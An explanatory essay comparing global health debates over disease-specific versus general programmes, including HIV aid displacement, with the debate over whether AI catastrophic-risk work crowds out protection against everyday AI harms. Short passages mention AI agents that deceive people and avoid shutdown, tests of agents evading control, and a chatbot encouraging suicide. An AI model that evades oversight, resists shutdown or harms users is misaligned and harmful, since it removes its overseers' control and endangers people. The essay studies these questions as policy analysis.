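# Do programmes against AI catastrophe weaken or strengthen protection against everyday AI harms? The evidence from global health and from AI

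## What are targeted and general programmes, in health and in AI?

Some people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) prepare for rare and very large disasters, such as humans losing control of a powerful AI system or terrorists using one to design a biological weapon. Others deal with harms that already happen, such as fraud, discriminatory hiring software and chatbots that give dangerous advice. Preparing for disaster takes money, skilled staff and government attention, and critics have argued for several years that people whom AI harms today are worse off as a result.

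Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made that case in 2023, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, had just published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Richards and his colleagues replied that such a priority "necessarily implies that we will divert attention and resources" from problems such as privacy, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They reasoned that governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can think about only so many risks. They wanted research on extinction to continue, but as a lower priority. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the same complaint in a November 2026 interview with Mills (2026), published as *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention"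 from immediate threats*.

Defenders answer that the two concerns can coexist. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi said in a 2025 University of Zurich press release that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Others go further and claim that the same tools serve both purposes. According to an essay in TIME, outside audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch AI systems subverting human control.

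People in global health have had much the same argument since the 1960s about how programmes that fight one disease affect ordinary medical care. Researchers have measured those effects many times, but they have not yet studied the effects of AI programmes as often.

### Vertical, horizontal and diagonal

Health planners call a programme vertical when it has its own goal, its own budget and often its own staff. Atun, Bennett and Duran (2008) define it as the work of "a specialized service using dedicated health workers" in *When do vertical (stand-alone) programmes have a place in health systems?*, a review of the debate for European health ministers. The horizontal approach funds permanent general services, which treat whatever illnesses patients have, and so tackles health problems "on a wide front and on a long-term basis". "Targeted" and "general" are plainer words for vertical and horizontal.

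Few programmes are purely targeted or purely general. Atun and colleagues separate four elements, any of which may be vertical while the rest are not: governance, organisation, funding and the delivery of care. Tuberculosis clinics in many former Soviet countries were vertical in nearly every respect, with their own budgets, managers and buildings. Childhood vaccination in many poorer countries has its own office in the health ministry and its own donor money, but the nurses who give the injections work in ordinary clinics. Two people arguing about whether "vertical programmes" do damage can therefore misunderstand each other if one means the funding and the other means the clinics.

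The diagonal approach is an attempt to avoid choosing between targeted and general programmes. Ooms, Van Damme and colleagues (2008), in *The 'diagonal' approach to Global Fund financing*, describe it as aiming for disease-specific results through improved health systems. A donor that wants to treat HIV needs laboratories, supply chains and nurses, and can fund them so that they also serve patients with other illnesses.

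### How the argument developed in health

The World Health Organization (WHO) made malaria a priority from its founding in 1948. *Re-imagining the control of malaria in tropical Africa* recounts how its first director general, Brock Chisholm, wrote that year that WHO had made the world think, perhaps for the first time, about eradicating the disease everywhere. By the late 1950s WHO and American agencies were running a vertical eradication campaign, which failed. The campaign against smallpox, by contrast, had ended the disease worldwide by 1980. Atun and colleagues report that the malaria failure is usually explained by the fact that the search for cases never became part of general health services. But they also cite smallpox as the standard example of a vertical programme that succeeded without harming the health system around it. The smallpox campaign had a vaccine that gives lasting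 protection, so the contrast is weak evidence about the effect of running a programme vertically.

Dissatisfaction with single-disease campaigns grew through the 1960s and 1970s. The historian Marcos Cueto (2004) traces it to sources including medical missionaries, China's village "barefoot doctors" and the physician John Bryant, who estimated that perhaps more than half of the world's people had no access to health care. In September 1978 delegates from 134 governments met at Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and approved by acclamation a declaration that put primary health care at the centre of public health. This meant basic care close to home, with trained lay workers, community participation, and links to clean water, housing and education. The slogan was "Health for All by the Year 2000".

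The declaration came without a budget. Cueto notes that WHO had no significant funds to train auxiliary staff or build health centres, and that poor countries were reluctant to move money they had already committed. *Health systems frameworks in their political context* points to the 1973 oil crisis and the recession after it, which had reduced enthusiasm for large health investments.

In 1979, within a year of Alma-Ata, heads of the large aid agencies met at a small conference in Bellagio, Italy, and discussed a paper by Julia Walsh and Kenneth Warren. It proposed "selective primary health care", a short package of cheap interventions against the main causes of death. *Resolving the vertical versus horizontal conundrum* explains that Walsh and Warren accepted Alma-Ata's comprehensive care as the right long-term goal, but called their own plan an interim strategy because they thought the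 full programme too expensive to achieve soon. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, took up the idea under its new director James Grant, and the package shrank to four items known as GOBI: growth monitoring, oral rehydration for diarrhoea, breastfeeding and immunisation.

Donors liked GOBI because they could count the results, but its interventions were also chosen partly for ease of delivery. Acute respiratory infections killed many infants but were left out, Cueto writes, because treatment seemed to require antibiotics that health workers without medical degrees could not legally give in many countries. Kenneth Newell, one of the architects of primary health care at WHO, called the selective version "a threat" and a "counter-revolution" that appealed mainly to funders with short-term goals. WHO and UNICEF, which had organised Alma-Ata together, openly disagreed over it in the early 1980s.

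Funding for targeted programmes grew enormously after 2000. Atun and colleagues write that general services in poor countries had often failed to deliver urgent treatments, and the UN's Millennium Development Goals set targets for particular conditions. Politics also contributed, because governments and private donors like to attach their names to a campaign against one killer disease, as Roberts observes in *Vertical and horizontal funding for health*.

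Four programmes matter most for the evidence. PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, is an HIV programme the United States began in 2003. It has paid for testing, prevention and antiretroviral drugs, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa. By about 2009 it was the largest donor for HIV programmes, according to the development organisation R4D. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria opened in 2002. It collects money from governments and private donors and makes grants to countries, whose ministries and charities carry out the work.

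Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, began in 2000 and brings together governments, UN agencies, vaccine makers and the Gates Foundation. It helps poorer countries buy vaccines and pay for some of the refrigeration and delivery. WHO, UNICEF, Rotary International and the US Centers for Disease Control launched the Global Polio Eradication Initiative in 1988 to end the spread of a single virus. Its vaccinators go from house to house in mass campaigns. Atun and colleagues place the initiative at the vertical end of their scale.

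By 2007 these programmes faced widespread criticism, much of it about HIV money that dwarfed national health budgets. The Center for Global Development's *Should All Vertical Programs Just Lie Down?* (2007) was sceptical of this criticism. It suggested that the trouble might be too much money for one disease, and have little to do with vertical organisation. Donors respond to appeals about particular diseases and people, so the choice might be between "money for vertical programs or no money at all". Unrestricted money might also go to expensive care for families well above the poverty line. *XVII International AIDS Conference* records a similar warning in 2008 from Julio Frenk, a former health minister of Mexico, that strengthening a health system without explicit priorities tends to benefit the affluent most.

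Frenk and others recommended the diagonal approach, which funders had already begun to adopt. In April 2007 the Global Fund's board agreed to consider financing comprehensive national health programmes. R4D reports that PEPFAR committed $638 million to health systems in the same year. These decisions show what donors intended, but outcome data are needed to determine whether general care improved.

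### The counterpart in AI

A catastrophic-risk programme is AI work that targets rare, very large harms. The British government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is an example because much of its work is testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. Other examples are the teams inside AI companies that check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and research groups such as the Center for AI Safety.

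Everyday harms are those that already occur often and fall on individuals or groups. No single system handles them. The US Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices, whether or not AI is involved. European data protection authorities enforce privacy law, equality bodies deal with discrimination, and courts hear claims from people who have suffered injury or loss. Civil society groups investigate and campaign. Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, one such group, say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that they also take long-term risks seriously, but that neither extreme hopes nor extreme fears about AI address who is responsible for it.

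General capacity means the staff, money, tools, data and legal powers that such institutions use to handle everyday harms. A targeted programme crowds out general capacity when it leaves that capacity smaller than it would otherwise have been. A regulator whose budget is growing has still lost capacity if the budget would have grown faster without the programme. Displacement is the form of crowding out in which a funder or government spends less of its own money because targeted money has arrived. Internal brain drain is the movement of skilled staff from general services into better-paid targeted programmes. A spillover is any effect, good or bad, outside a programme's target. The distraction hypothesis holds that talk of AI catastrophe lowers concern about everyday harms or action on them.

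The two areas are clearly separate, at least in research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a struggle between "AI safety" and "AI ethics" over scarce resources such as attention and funding. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two sets of concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 59 papers tried to connect the two fields, and 32 were openly confrontational. "Disengaged" need not mean hostile, because a narrow technical paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest score for engagement. The result shows that most papers in each field don't engage with the other, but not whether either field has taken resources from the other.

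The health and AI terms do not match exactly, because the health terms describe how work is organised, while the AI terms describe the size and frequency of a harm. HIV was killing around two million people a year when PEPFAR began, so PEPFAR was a vertical programme against a very common harm. Similarly, an AI company could target an everyday harm by setting up a dedicated team for chatbot conversations about self-harm. The closest health equivalent to a catastrophic-risk programme is probably polio eradication, which still has a large budget although polio now paralyses few children.

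The four elements from Atun and colleagues carry over more easily. If an ordinary consumer authority enforces a law on catastrophic risk, the goal is targeted and the delivery is general. Their conditions for choosing a vertical programme are useful too. One is that the service is very complex and needs highly skilled staff. Testing whether AI models can help with pathogens fits this condition, since few consumer regulators employ virologists.

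### Cases that strain the distinction

If criminals used thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to defraud pensioners of modest sums, banks, police and consumer agencies would deal with the complaints. This would be an everyday harm even if the total loss were enormous. Yet agents that can deceive people, gather money and avoid shutdown have many of the abilities that worry catastrophic-risk researchers. It therefore makes sense to classify programmes by their goals rather than try to classify the event. A government test of whether agents can evade control belongs to a catastrophic-risk programme, and if a bank's fraud team later uses the results, that is a good spillover. Work on everyday harms can also help protect against catastrophe. Richards and colleagues argue that the obvious defence against a superintelligent manipulator is to work on today's AI-assisted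 scams.

A chatbot that encourages suicide in many of its users is harder to classify. Each death is an individual tragedy of a kind that courts and consumer regulators know how to handle. But millions of people use one company's model, so a single flaw can harm many of them in the same way at once, and the combined deaths could amount to a disaster. The model may also be behaving in ways its makers tried to prevent, which is the central problem of research on loss of control. The harm is still an everyday one by the definitions above, because it recurs and reaches people one by one, but everyday harms can be large in total.

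The deepest challenge comes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In the usual picture, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, an abrupt event kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, writes of "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions build up and worsen one another until society can no longer absorb shocks. A trigger that a healthier society would have survived then causes an irreversible collapse.

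Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario for 2040. In it, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance has worn away trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could manage any one of these problems, but not all of them at once, because economic, political and military systems depend on one another and failures spread between them.

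The argument that such a path is possible is persuasive, but it gives no probability. Kasirzadeh grants that not all everyday harms have existential implications, and expressly leaves aside how to judge where the critical threshold lies, so a regulator cannot use the argument to identify the harms that do. The scenario also includes private laboratories using AI to make deadlier pathogens, a threat that catastrophic-risk programmes already target, so some of its force comes from the decisive kind of danger. If Kasirzadeh is even partly right, however, crowding out is a problem even for those concerned only with catastrophic risk, because a programme that took resources from consumer, privacy and equality regulators would raise the risk of catastrophe by one route while lowering it by another.

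## How could a targeted programme weaken or strengthen general capacity?

Targeted programmes and general services both need money, skilled people, managers' time and political attention. Whether a targeted programme weakens general services depends mainly on whether the supply of these resources is fixed. If a district has ten nurses and cannot find an eleventh, every nurse who joins an HIV clinic leaves another service short. The clinic can hire without taking staff from other services if trained nurses are looking for work. Richards and his colleagues assumed a fixed supply when they argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year. The Center for Global Development assumed that the supply could change when it warned that donors might give nothing without appeals for single diseases.

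### How a programme can take capacity away

When a donor starts paying for HIV care, a finance ministry can cut its own health budget and spend the savings on something else. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, regard this as ordinary behaviour, because a government also has schools, roads and police to pay for, so it treats aid as extra income and spreads it across its budget. They note that US state and local governments that received grants from a higher level of government displaced between 10 and 75 cents of each dollar, whatever the grant was for. Estimates of displacement for health aid also vary widely.

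Batniji and Bendavid suggest that governments are more likely to displace aid when it is untargeted, or when it pays for something they already funded. Aid that extends an existing programme leaves them less to cut. The health service loses displaced money whether the government spends it on new cars for the cabinet or on something that may still do some good, such as a water chlorination plant.

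Programmes can also hire away staff, usually by paying more. *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) studied a large international charity that entered 66 of 127 poor villages, picked at random, in 2010. The government relied on unpaid volunteers to visit mothers and young children at home. The charity's workers made similar visits, but earned about $19 a month by selling goods such as soap. In villages that already had a government health worker, the charity hired that person about half the time, and the share of households that received care from any health worker fell by 13.8 percentage points.

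Care probably declined, even though the same person was still in the village, because the charity paid commission on sales and nothing for giving care, so workers spent more of their time selling. In villages with no government health worker, the charity's arrival raised coverage by 31.1 points. But schools there became 5.2 points less likely to have opened at all in the previous week, apparently as a result. Deserranno and colleagues had no data on teachers, but they suspect that the charity was employing them part time. The published version of the study, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2025), concludes that the charity often took the government's worker where skilled labour was scarce, but found a second person and added to government care where it was more abundant.

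Staff who stay in their jobs may still lose time to a programme's training, supervision and paperwork. Cavalli, Bamba and colleagues (2010), in *Interactions between Global Health Initiatives and Country Health Systems*, observed a 2007 campaign against five tropical diseases in Mali. Each district had to handle about 25 new forms, and the head nurse of each health centre spent more than ten working days on the campaign. Nobody covered for the nurses, and most of the 16 centres observed cut or stopped routine care. The two centres that kept all their services running both had a full staff and an experienced, well-regarded head nurse, which suggests that this kind of burden does most damage where a service has no spare capacity.

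Ministers and senior officials also have limited attention. In Uganda in 2005, three large AIDS programmes brought in $167 million, while the health ministry's total budget was $112 million. According to *Global Health Actors Claim To Support Health System Strengthening*, the ministry had to outsource key management functions for those programmes. But the space on a government's agenda may be less fixed than it looks. In *Investment in HIV/AIDS programs*, Yu, Souteyrand and colleagues (2008), four of the five of whom worked in WHO's HIV department, argue that the AIDS effort made governments more aware of public health in general and more willing to prioritise it. A parliament's time is closer to fixed, at least within one session, although a single law can address more than one problem.

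### How a programme can add capacity

A targeted programme can strengthen general capacity by building facilities that other services can use, such as a warehouse for HIV drugs that can also hold antibiotics. The Center for Global Development's *HIV/AIDS Funding and Health Systems* (2008) reports that three large AIDS donors in Mozambique, Uganda and Zambia tended to buy HIV drugs separately, but stored and distributed them through the national system, which gained warehouse space and better information technology. In Cambodia, Yu and colleagues report, HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programmes helped build and repair laboratories used by whole district hospitals.

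This path works only if the equipment has spare capacity and the programme lets others use it. How the money flows affects both. In Mozambique, more than 90% of PEPFAR's money went to American organisations, outside the government's budget, according to *NGOs, austerity, and universal health coverage in Mozambique*. Those organisations mostly worked inside public clinics, so some sharing was possible. But much of what they supplied was specific to HIV, and their training was usually a two- or three-day seminar.

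Training adds to general capacity only if people learn something new that is useful beyond the programme and then work in general services. PEPFAR's officials count 340,000 health workers trained, but that figure does not show how many met those conditions. In Mali, several participants told Cavalli's team that the campaign's course repeated earlier ones. A programme's own staff can also treat other patients. *Analysis of maternal and child health spillover effects in PEPFAR countries* (Gaumer, Crown and colleagues, 2023) cites costing studies from several countries in which clinicians whom PEPFAR paid to work only on HIV could spend 30% to 40% of their time on general primary care.

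Successful treatment of the target disease also frees beds and staff. Yu and colleagues report that before antiretroviral drugs arrived, people with AIDS occupied half of all medical hospital beds in sub-Saharan Africa, and 80% in some East African countries. Michel Kazatchkine, then head of the Global Fund, argued in 2008 that HIV money was "allowing hospitals to become hospitals again", according to *XVII International AIDS Conference*. The drugs also kept health workers alive. In Malawi, a year of treatment had saved the lives of at least 250 of the 1,022 health workers who received it. But clinics must see patients on HIV drugs for the rest of their lives, so outpatient work offsets some of the saving in hospital work.

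A programme can reduce caseload only if the disease it targets is already putting many people in hospital. HIV was, but polio in its last years was not, and a programme against a disaster that has never happened cannot reduce anyone's current workload.

Lastly, a targeted programme could increase the total budget if its appeals bring in money that people would not otherwise have given. Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, tested whether this happens using American tax records and the 327 fatal tornadoes between 2002 and 2017. People who lived in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path gave about $2 million more in total for each death, and charities in their own areas did not lose donations. Total giving was therefore not fixed, at least for a short local emergency. Appeals repeated every year for decades may have a different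 effect.

The rest of the evidence on giving is mixed. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that Americans do substitute between charitable and political donations. The total people donate may be flexible for some pairs of causes and fixed for others.

Pools also become more flexible with time. A health service cannot produce experienced nurses in a month, but it can in several years if someone pays for the training. So a programme may weaken general services at first and strengthen them later, and a study that stops after two years could measure only the weakening.

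### A simple model

These effects fit into one formula. Suppose a programme spends an amount V. Each unit of V displaces d units of general spending and yields s units of use to general services. General capacity then changes by

(s − d)V

General capacity grows if s is larger than d and shrinks if d is larger. For example, a $10 million programme with d = 0.3 and s = 0.1 leaves general services $2 million worse off.

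The formula leaves out the programme's effect on its own target. A malaria campaign that takes resources from general clinics may still save more lives than the clinics would have saved with them. The formula also adds unlike things together, so a district that gains a laboratory and loses its midwives could show a net change of zero.

The values of s and d can also change as a programme grows. In *Methods for evaluating the impact of vertical programs on health systems*, Closser, Rosenthal and colleagues (2012) set out to test whether polio eradication first improved the quality of general services, then harmed them once the number of campaigns rose, to as many as 11 a year in parts of South Asia. If so, s − d can start positive and turn negative.

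In an invented example, a programme employs 100 nurses, 60 of them taken from public clinics. It trains 30 more nurses, who join those clinics. Its own nurses spend 20% of their time on general care, which equals 20 full-time nurses. General care therefore loses the equivalent of 10 full-time nurses (−60 + 30 + 20 = −10). In the formula, V is 100 nurses, d is 0.6 and s is 0.5.

If the programme's nurses spend 40% of their time on general care instead, the result is −60 + 30 + 40 = +10. The break-even point is 30%, the bottom of the range that Gaumer and colleagues cite for PEPFAR's clinicians. The match is a coincidence because the other numbers are made up, but the example shows that an ordinary difference in how clinicians spend their week can turn a net loss into a net gain. Someone who counted only the 60 departures would call the programme harmful in both cases.

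### Compared with what?

The example assumes that all 60 nurses would have stayed in the public clinics. If 20 of them would have emigrated or retired anyway, the programme took only 40 nurses from the clinics, and the net change at 20% becomes +10. The same applies to the 30 trainees, some of whom might have qualified without the programme. Economists call what would have happened without the programme the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so any comparison with it is an estimate.

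A falling share of spending is a poor substitute for this comparison, though people often use it as one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that general care receives $80 million of a $100 million total. After a large HIV programme arrives, general care receives $90 million of $150 million. Its share has dropped from 80% to 60%, but it has $10 million more to spend. The programme has crowded out general care only if general care would have received more than $90 million without it.

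Aid for reproductive health shows how hard it can be to tell whether a targeted programme has drawn money away from other care. Donors gave $890 million for reproductive health in 1992 and $887 million in 2005, adjusted for inflation, according to Yu and colleagues. AIDS funding rose almost fortyfold between 1996 and 2007, to just under $10 billion. Reproductive health's share of aid therefore fell sharply, although the amount barely changed. Donors were giving more for other areas of health over the same period, so funding for reproductive health would plausibly have grown too if it had not competed with AIDS. But donors may have lost interest in it for other reasons, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

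### How researchers measure the effect

A targeted programme could plausibly weaken or strengthen general capacity, so researchers have to measure which it does and by how much. The best design assigns the programme at random, as in the Ugandan villages, because places with and without it then differ only by chance, apart from the programme itself. Governments and donors rarely allow this. They send programmes where the need is greatest or where the clinics are good enough to run them, and in either case simply comparing places that have the programme with places that don't is misleading.

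The most common alternative is difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change over time in places with the programme and subtract the change over the same period in places without it. If vaccination coverage rises from 60% to 75% in programme districts, and from 70% to 80% in the others, the estimated effect is 15 − 10 = 5 percentage points. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate is valid only if both would have changed by the same amount without the programme, an assumption known as parallel trends.

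Nobody can check that assumption fully, because it concerns events that did not occur. Researchers usually test whether the groups moved together in the years before the programme. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, warn that such tests often have too little statistical power to detect a real difference. The basic method also assumes that the programme has no effect on the comparison places. If nurses leave a comparison district to take jobs in the programme, that district does worse and the programme looks better than it was.

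Kates, Crown and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing PEPFAR's Health Spillover Effects Beyond HIV*, applied the design to 90 countries that received PEPFAR money and 67 that received little or none. They adjusted for income, HIV prevalence and other starting conditions, but acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they could not observe. In 1990 about 115 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five in the PEPFAR countries, against about 45 in the others. If child deaths had fallen by a third in both groups, the subtraction would have shown an apparent benefit of about 23 fewer deaths per 1,000 in the PEPFAR countries, even if PEPFAR had no effect.

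Gaumer and colleagues, who studied the same countries up to 2018, guarded against this by repeating their analysis with logarithms, which compare percentage changes. The pattern of results held. But maternal mortality generally failed their check on earlier trends when they allowed for the year each country joined.

Polio eradication is harder still to study, because it reached nearly every country and left no untreated group for comparison. Closser and colleagues therefore compared places with many campaigns a year to places with few. But by then planners were sending the most campaigns to regions where routine vaccination was weakest, so frequent campaigns and poor services would appear together even if the campaigns had not weakened the services. The team also placed observers in eight districts. Where the statistical analysis showed no effect, the observers often saw small gains and losses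 that cancelled out. Identifying these separately could help planners keep the gains and remove the losses.

Other researchers compare individual clinics or hospitals. One study that Gaumer and colleagues cite covered 257 facilities in eight African countries and tested whether women without HIV were more likely to give birth in facilities with more HIV funding. Such comparisons can show how HIV funding affects other care more directly than national averages can. Their main weakness is selection, because donors may prefer clinics that already have a good manager and reliable electricity, and those clinics would attract more mothers anyway. Asking staff what a programme did for them introduces a different bias. Nsubuga, Masiira and colleagues (2018), in *The contribution of the polio eradication initiative on the operations and outcomes*, point out that earlier assessments relied on people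 the polio programme paid, who were probably inclined to report benefits.

Survey experiments suit questions about attention, and some researchers have used them to test whether reading about AI catastrophe lowers concern about everyday harms. They randomly assign people different texts, then ask what worries them or what they would fund. Because assignment is random, differences between the groups' answers can be attributed to the texts. But answers given minutes after reading may not last, and may not predict what voters, donors or ministers do with real money. For example, Deryugina and Marx note that in many laboratory experiments, people who get a chance or an incentive to give to one charity give less to others, but they found no such loss when they studied records of actual donations after tornadoes.

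## Did money for single diseases replace money for general health care?

Money for general health care could have fallen in two ways. Donors could have moved aid from general health services to HIV, or the governments that received aid could have spent less of their own money on health. The evidence on each possibility comes from different data.

### Did donors move money from general care to HIV?

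The best-known figures on donors come from a 2009 study by Shiffman, Berlan and Hafner. *Is the backlash against AIDS-specific funding justified?* (Allan, 2010) reports the study's main result: between 1998 and 2007, HIV's share of international health aid rose from 5.5% to almost half, while the share for strengthening health systems fell from 62.3% to 23.9%.

But donors gave health systems fewer dollars in 2007 than in 1998 only if total health aid grew less than about 2.6-fold in between (62.3 divided by 23.9). Total health aid grew by more than that under some ways of counting and by less under others.

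According to *Spending on health and HIV/AIDS*, a study of 188 countries, health aid was $12.0 billion in 2000, in 2017 dollars. It grew by 4.8% a year in the 1990s and by 11.2% a year from 2000 to 2010. Those rates imply that it rose 2.3-fold, from about $10.9 billion in 1998 to $25.2 billion in 2007. If Shiffman's shares are applied to those totals, money for health systems would have fallen from $6.8 billion to $6.0 billion.

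In *Efficiency considerations of donor fatigue, universal access to ARTs and health systems*, Grépin used the aid database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and found that health aid grew by an average of 23.4% a year from 2001 to 2003 and 22.8% a year from 2004 to 2006. Six years of growth at those rates multiply total health aid by about 3.5. Even if aid had not grown at all in the other three years, money for health systems would have risen by a third.

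The OECD totals are probably the better match, because Shiffman had used the same database in an earlier paper, as the Center for Global Development notes. But Grépin's figures are commitments, and donors can promise more than they spend when aid is growing fast. HIV's share of health aid is also uncertain. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* puts it at either 23% or 47% in 2007, depending on the data source. *The funding landscape for HIV in Asia and the Pacific* cites an earlier WHO analysis of the OECD data that gave 32% for 2002 to 2006.

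Allan also points out that Shiffman's team assigned each grant to one category according to its main purpose, so an HIV grant that also paid for a general laboratory counted entirely as HIV money. After adjusting for inflation, the roughly $640 million that PEPFAR put into health systems in 2007 is about enough to cancel the $0.8 billion fall in the less favourable calculation, although some of it paid for training that was useful mainly for HIV.

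The clearest loss was in American aid. Shiffman, writing for the Center for Global Development, reported that HIV grew from 9% to 43% of US health and population aid between 1998 and 2003, while the share for strengthening health sectors dropped from 20% to 1%. The total would have had to grow about twentyfold to keep health-sector funding steady, and it did not. But *'Show me the money'*, an analysis of American health aid over a longer period, from 1995 to 2019, found no significant change in funding for health systems. HIV was the main reason the total grew, and funding for other specific diseases also rose sharply.

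General care lost no money if donors such as the US Congress would not have given the HIV money to any other health cause. Some evidence suggests they would not have. Grépin found no fall through 2009 in aid for purposes other than HIV, and Lieberman, Gottret and colleagues (2009), in *International Health Financing and the Response to AIDS*, found large absolute increases in other areas of health. These totals include other targeted programmes, such as malaria control, so they could have risen even if funding for general care did not.

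HIV aid grew by 34.3% a year from 2004 to 2006, but by only 6.1% a year from 2007 to 2009. Growth in other health aid was also slower in those later years than in most of the decade. It should have picked up if HIV had been absorbing money that other health causes would have received. This is weak evidence, because the financial crisis was squeezing every aid budget by then, but it fits the view that much of the HIV money was additional. Donors as a whole probably did not take much away from general care, but they gave most of the new money to other causes.

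### Did governments cut their own health spending?

Most of the later argument is about an estimate by Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010) in *Public financing of health in developing countries*. They studied 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. Few governments publish what they spend on health from their own revenue, so they took each government's total health spending, which includes aid, and subtracted the aid that donors recorded giving to that government. They then estimated how the remainder changed as aid changed, allowing for national income, the size of government, HIV prevalence and debt relief.

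They found that for every extra dollar of health aid a government received, it spent $0.43 to $1.14 less of its own money on health. The range is wide mainly because the lower estimates, $0.43 and $0.46, cover only the immediate response, while the higher ones, $1.01 and $1.14, also count the way an early reduction carries forward as each year's budget builds on the last.

Even so, developing countries' own public spending on health roughly doubled over the period. In central, eastern and southern Africa, health's share of government spending fell between 1999–2002 and 2003–2006, but the amount spent on health still rose. Displacement mostly meant that governments' health spending grew more slowly.

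Aid to charities and other non-government bodies showed the opposite pattern. Each dollar was associated with $0.58 to $1.72 more government spending on health. It is hard to see why a finance ministry would respond to a dollar of aid that never passes through its budget by adding more than a dollar of its own, rather than ignoring it. Lu and colleagues could not identify a mechanism. Donors may have funded charities in countries where the government was already expanding its health services, in which case the aid did not cause the increase.

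Displacement can hurt general care even when total health spending goes up. Suppose a donor gives a government $10 million for HIV treatment, and the finance ministry takes $4.3 million out of the health budget in response. Health as a whole has gained $5.7 million. But the donor is watching the HIV programme, so the health ministry has to make the cuts elsewhere. Lu and colleagues thought they would most probably fall on primary care, district hospitals and staff development. If so, general care is $4.3 million worse off. Lu and colleagues lacked the data to check which services lost money, which is the main reason their finding can't show what happened to general care.

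### How reliable is the estimate?

Farag and colleagues had reported a much smaller effect in 2009. They found that each dollar of health aid to low-income countries was associated with a $0.14 fall in government health spending, according to Batniji and Bendavid. Lu's estimate of the immediate effect in low-income countries was $0.32 to $0.35, so the choice of countries explains only part of the difference between the two studies.

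Poor data could explain much more of the result. WHO lacked usable reports for 35% of the figures on government health spending (44% for low-income countries), so Lu's team estimated them statistically. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also publishes figures for this spending, but their correlation with WHO's was only 0.65. Of the $19 billion in health aid that donors paid out in 2006, the team could trace only $5.7 billion to particular countries in the study.

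The subtraction can also show displacement where there was none. Suppose a government spends $70 million of its own money on health every year. Donors record giving it $20 million in the first year and $30 million in the second, but the extra $10 million goes straight to foreign consultants and never enters the government's accounts. Those accounts show $90 million in both years. Subtracting the recorded aid leaves $70 million and then $60 million, so the government seems to have cut its own spending by $10 million, although that spending did not change.

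Lu's team knew that measurement errors could bias the result, so they used a technique that predicts each year's aid and spending from earlier years and relies on the predictable part, which such errors should affect less. But with too many predictors, the technique starts to fit the errors again. The economist David Roodman, who wrote widely used software for the technique, set out his doubts about the displacement evidence in a 2012 letter to *The Lancet*.

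Batniji and Bendavid published an essay the same year that also questioned the analysis, but they retracted it because of errors in their statistical model and reporting, so it no longer counts as evidence against displacement. In 2013, they accepted that Lu's findings agreed with earlier work. Their remaining objection was that the average hid large differences between governments. In Lu's data, some governments spent less as health aid rose, while others spent the same or more. They added that bad data might explain some of these differences.

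Murray, Dieleman and colleagues replied on the same day in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (2013). The four authors, two of whom (Murray and Lu) had worked on the original study, repeated the estimate of $0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of $0.24 to $0.67. They argued that the critics' models did not properly allow for how aid and domestic spending influence each other over time. But they wanted much better data, and agreed that nobody knew when and where displacement was greatest.

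Dieleman and Hanlon had both signed the reply, but in *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure* (2013) they described research on the question as contradictory. They set out to measure displacement again and to test whether governments respond to falling aid as they do to rising aid.

### The flypaper effect, and where displaced money goes

Some displacement is likely, because health aid is extra income to governments. When total government spending rose in Lu's data, only 2% to 6% of the increase went to health. A government that handled aid the same way would leave at most 6 cents of each aid dollar in the health sector and move the rest elsewhere.

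Governments usually leave far more than that in the area the money was meant for. Economists call this the flypaper effect, because the money sticks where it hits. American state and local governments, for instance, left 25 to 90 cents of each grant dollar there. Batniji and Bendavid therefore think the surprising thing about health aid is how much of it stays in health.

Lu's lower estimates fit this pattern, since they imply that each dollar of aid raised total health spending by 54 to 57 cents. The higher estimates, which put displacement above a dollar, do not fit, because they imply that health aid slightly *reduced* total health spending, and ordinary budgeting gives no reason for that. But those estimates are imprecise. The standard error reported for the $1.14 estimate implies a 95% range of about $0.61 to $1.67, which means that much of the aid may have added to health spending even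 over the longer run.

Displaced money may still do good. Medical Xpress (2010) quoted commentators on Lu's study who asked whether health ministries' budgets should grow at the expense of preventing road accidents, which may be the transport ministry's job. Batniji and Bendavid cite an analysis of aid to all sectors, which found that aid staying in its intended sector did no more than displaced aid to raise economic growth, increase spending on the sectors that matter most to the poor, or reduce infant deaths. The analysis also found no link between displacement and bad governance.

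This is a good reply to donors who fear that governments waste displaced aid, but it is incomplete because, according to Murray and colleagues, nobody really knows where displaced health money goes. It could pay for schools, soldiers or larger financial reserves.

### Newer estimates

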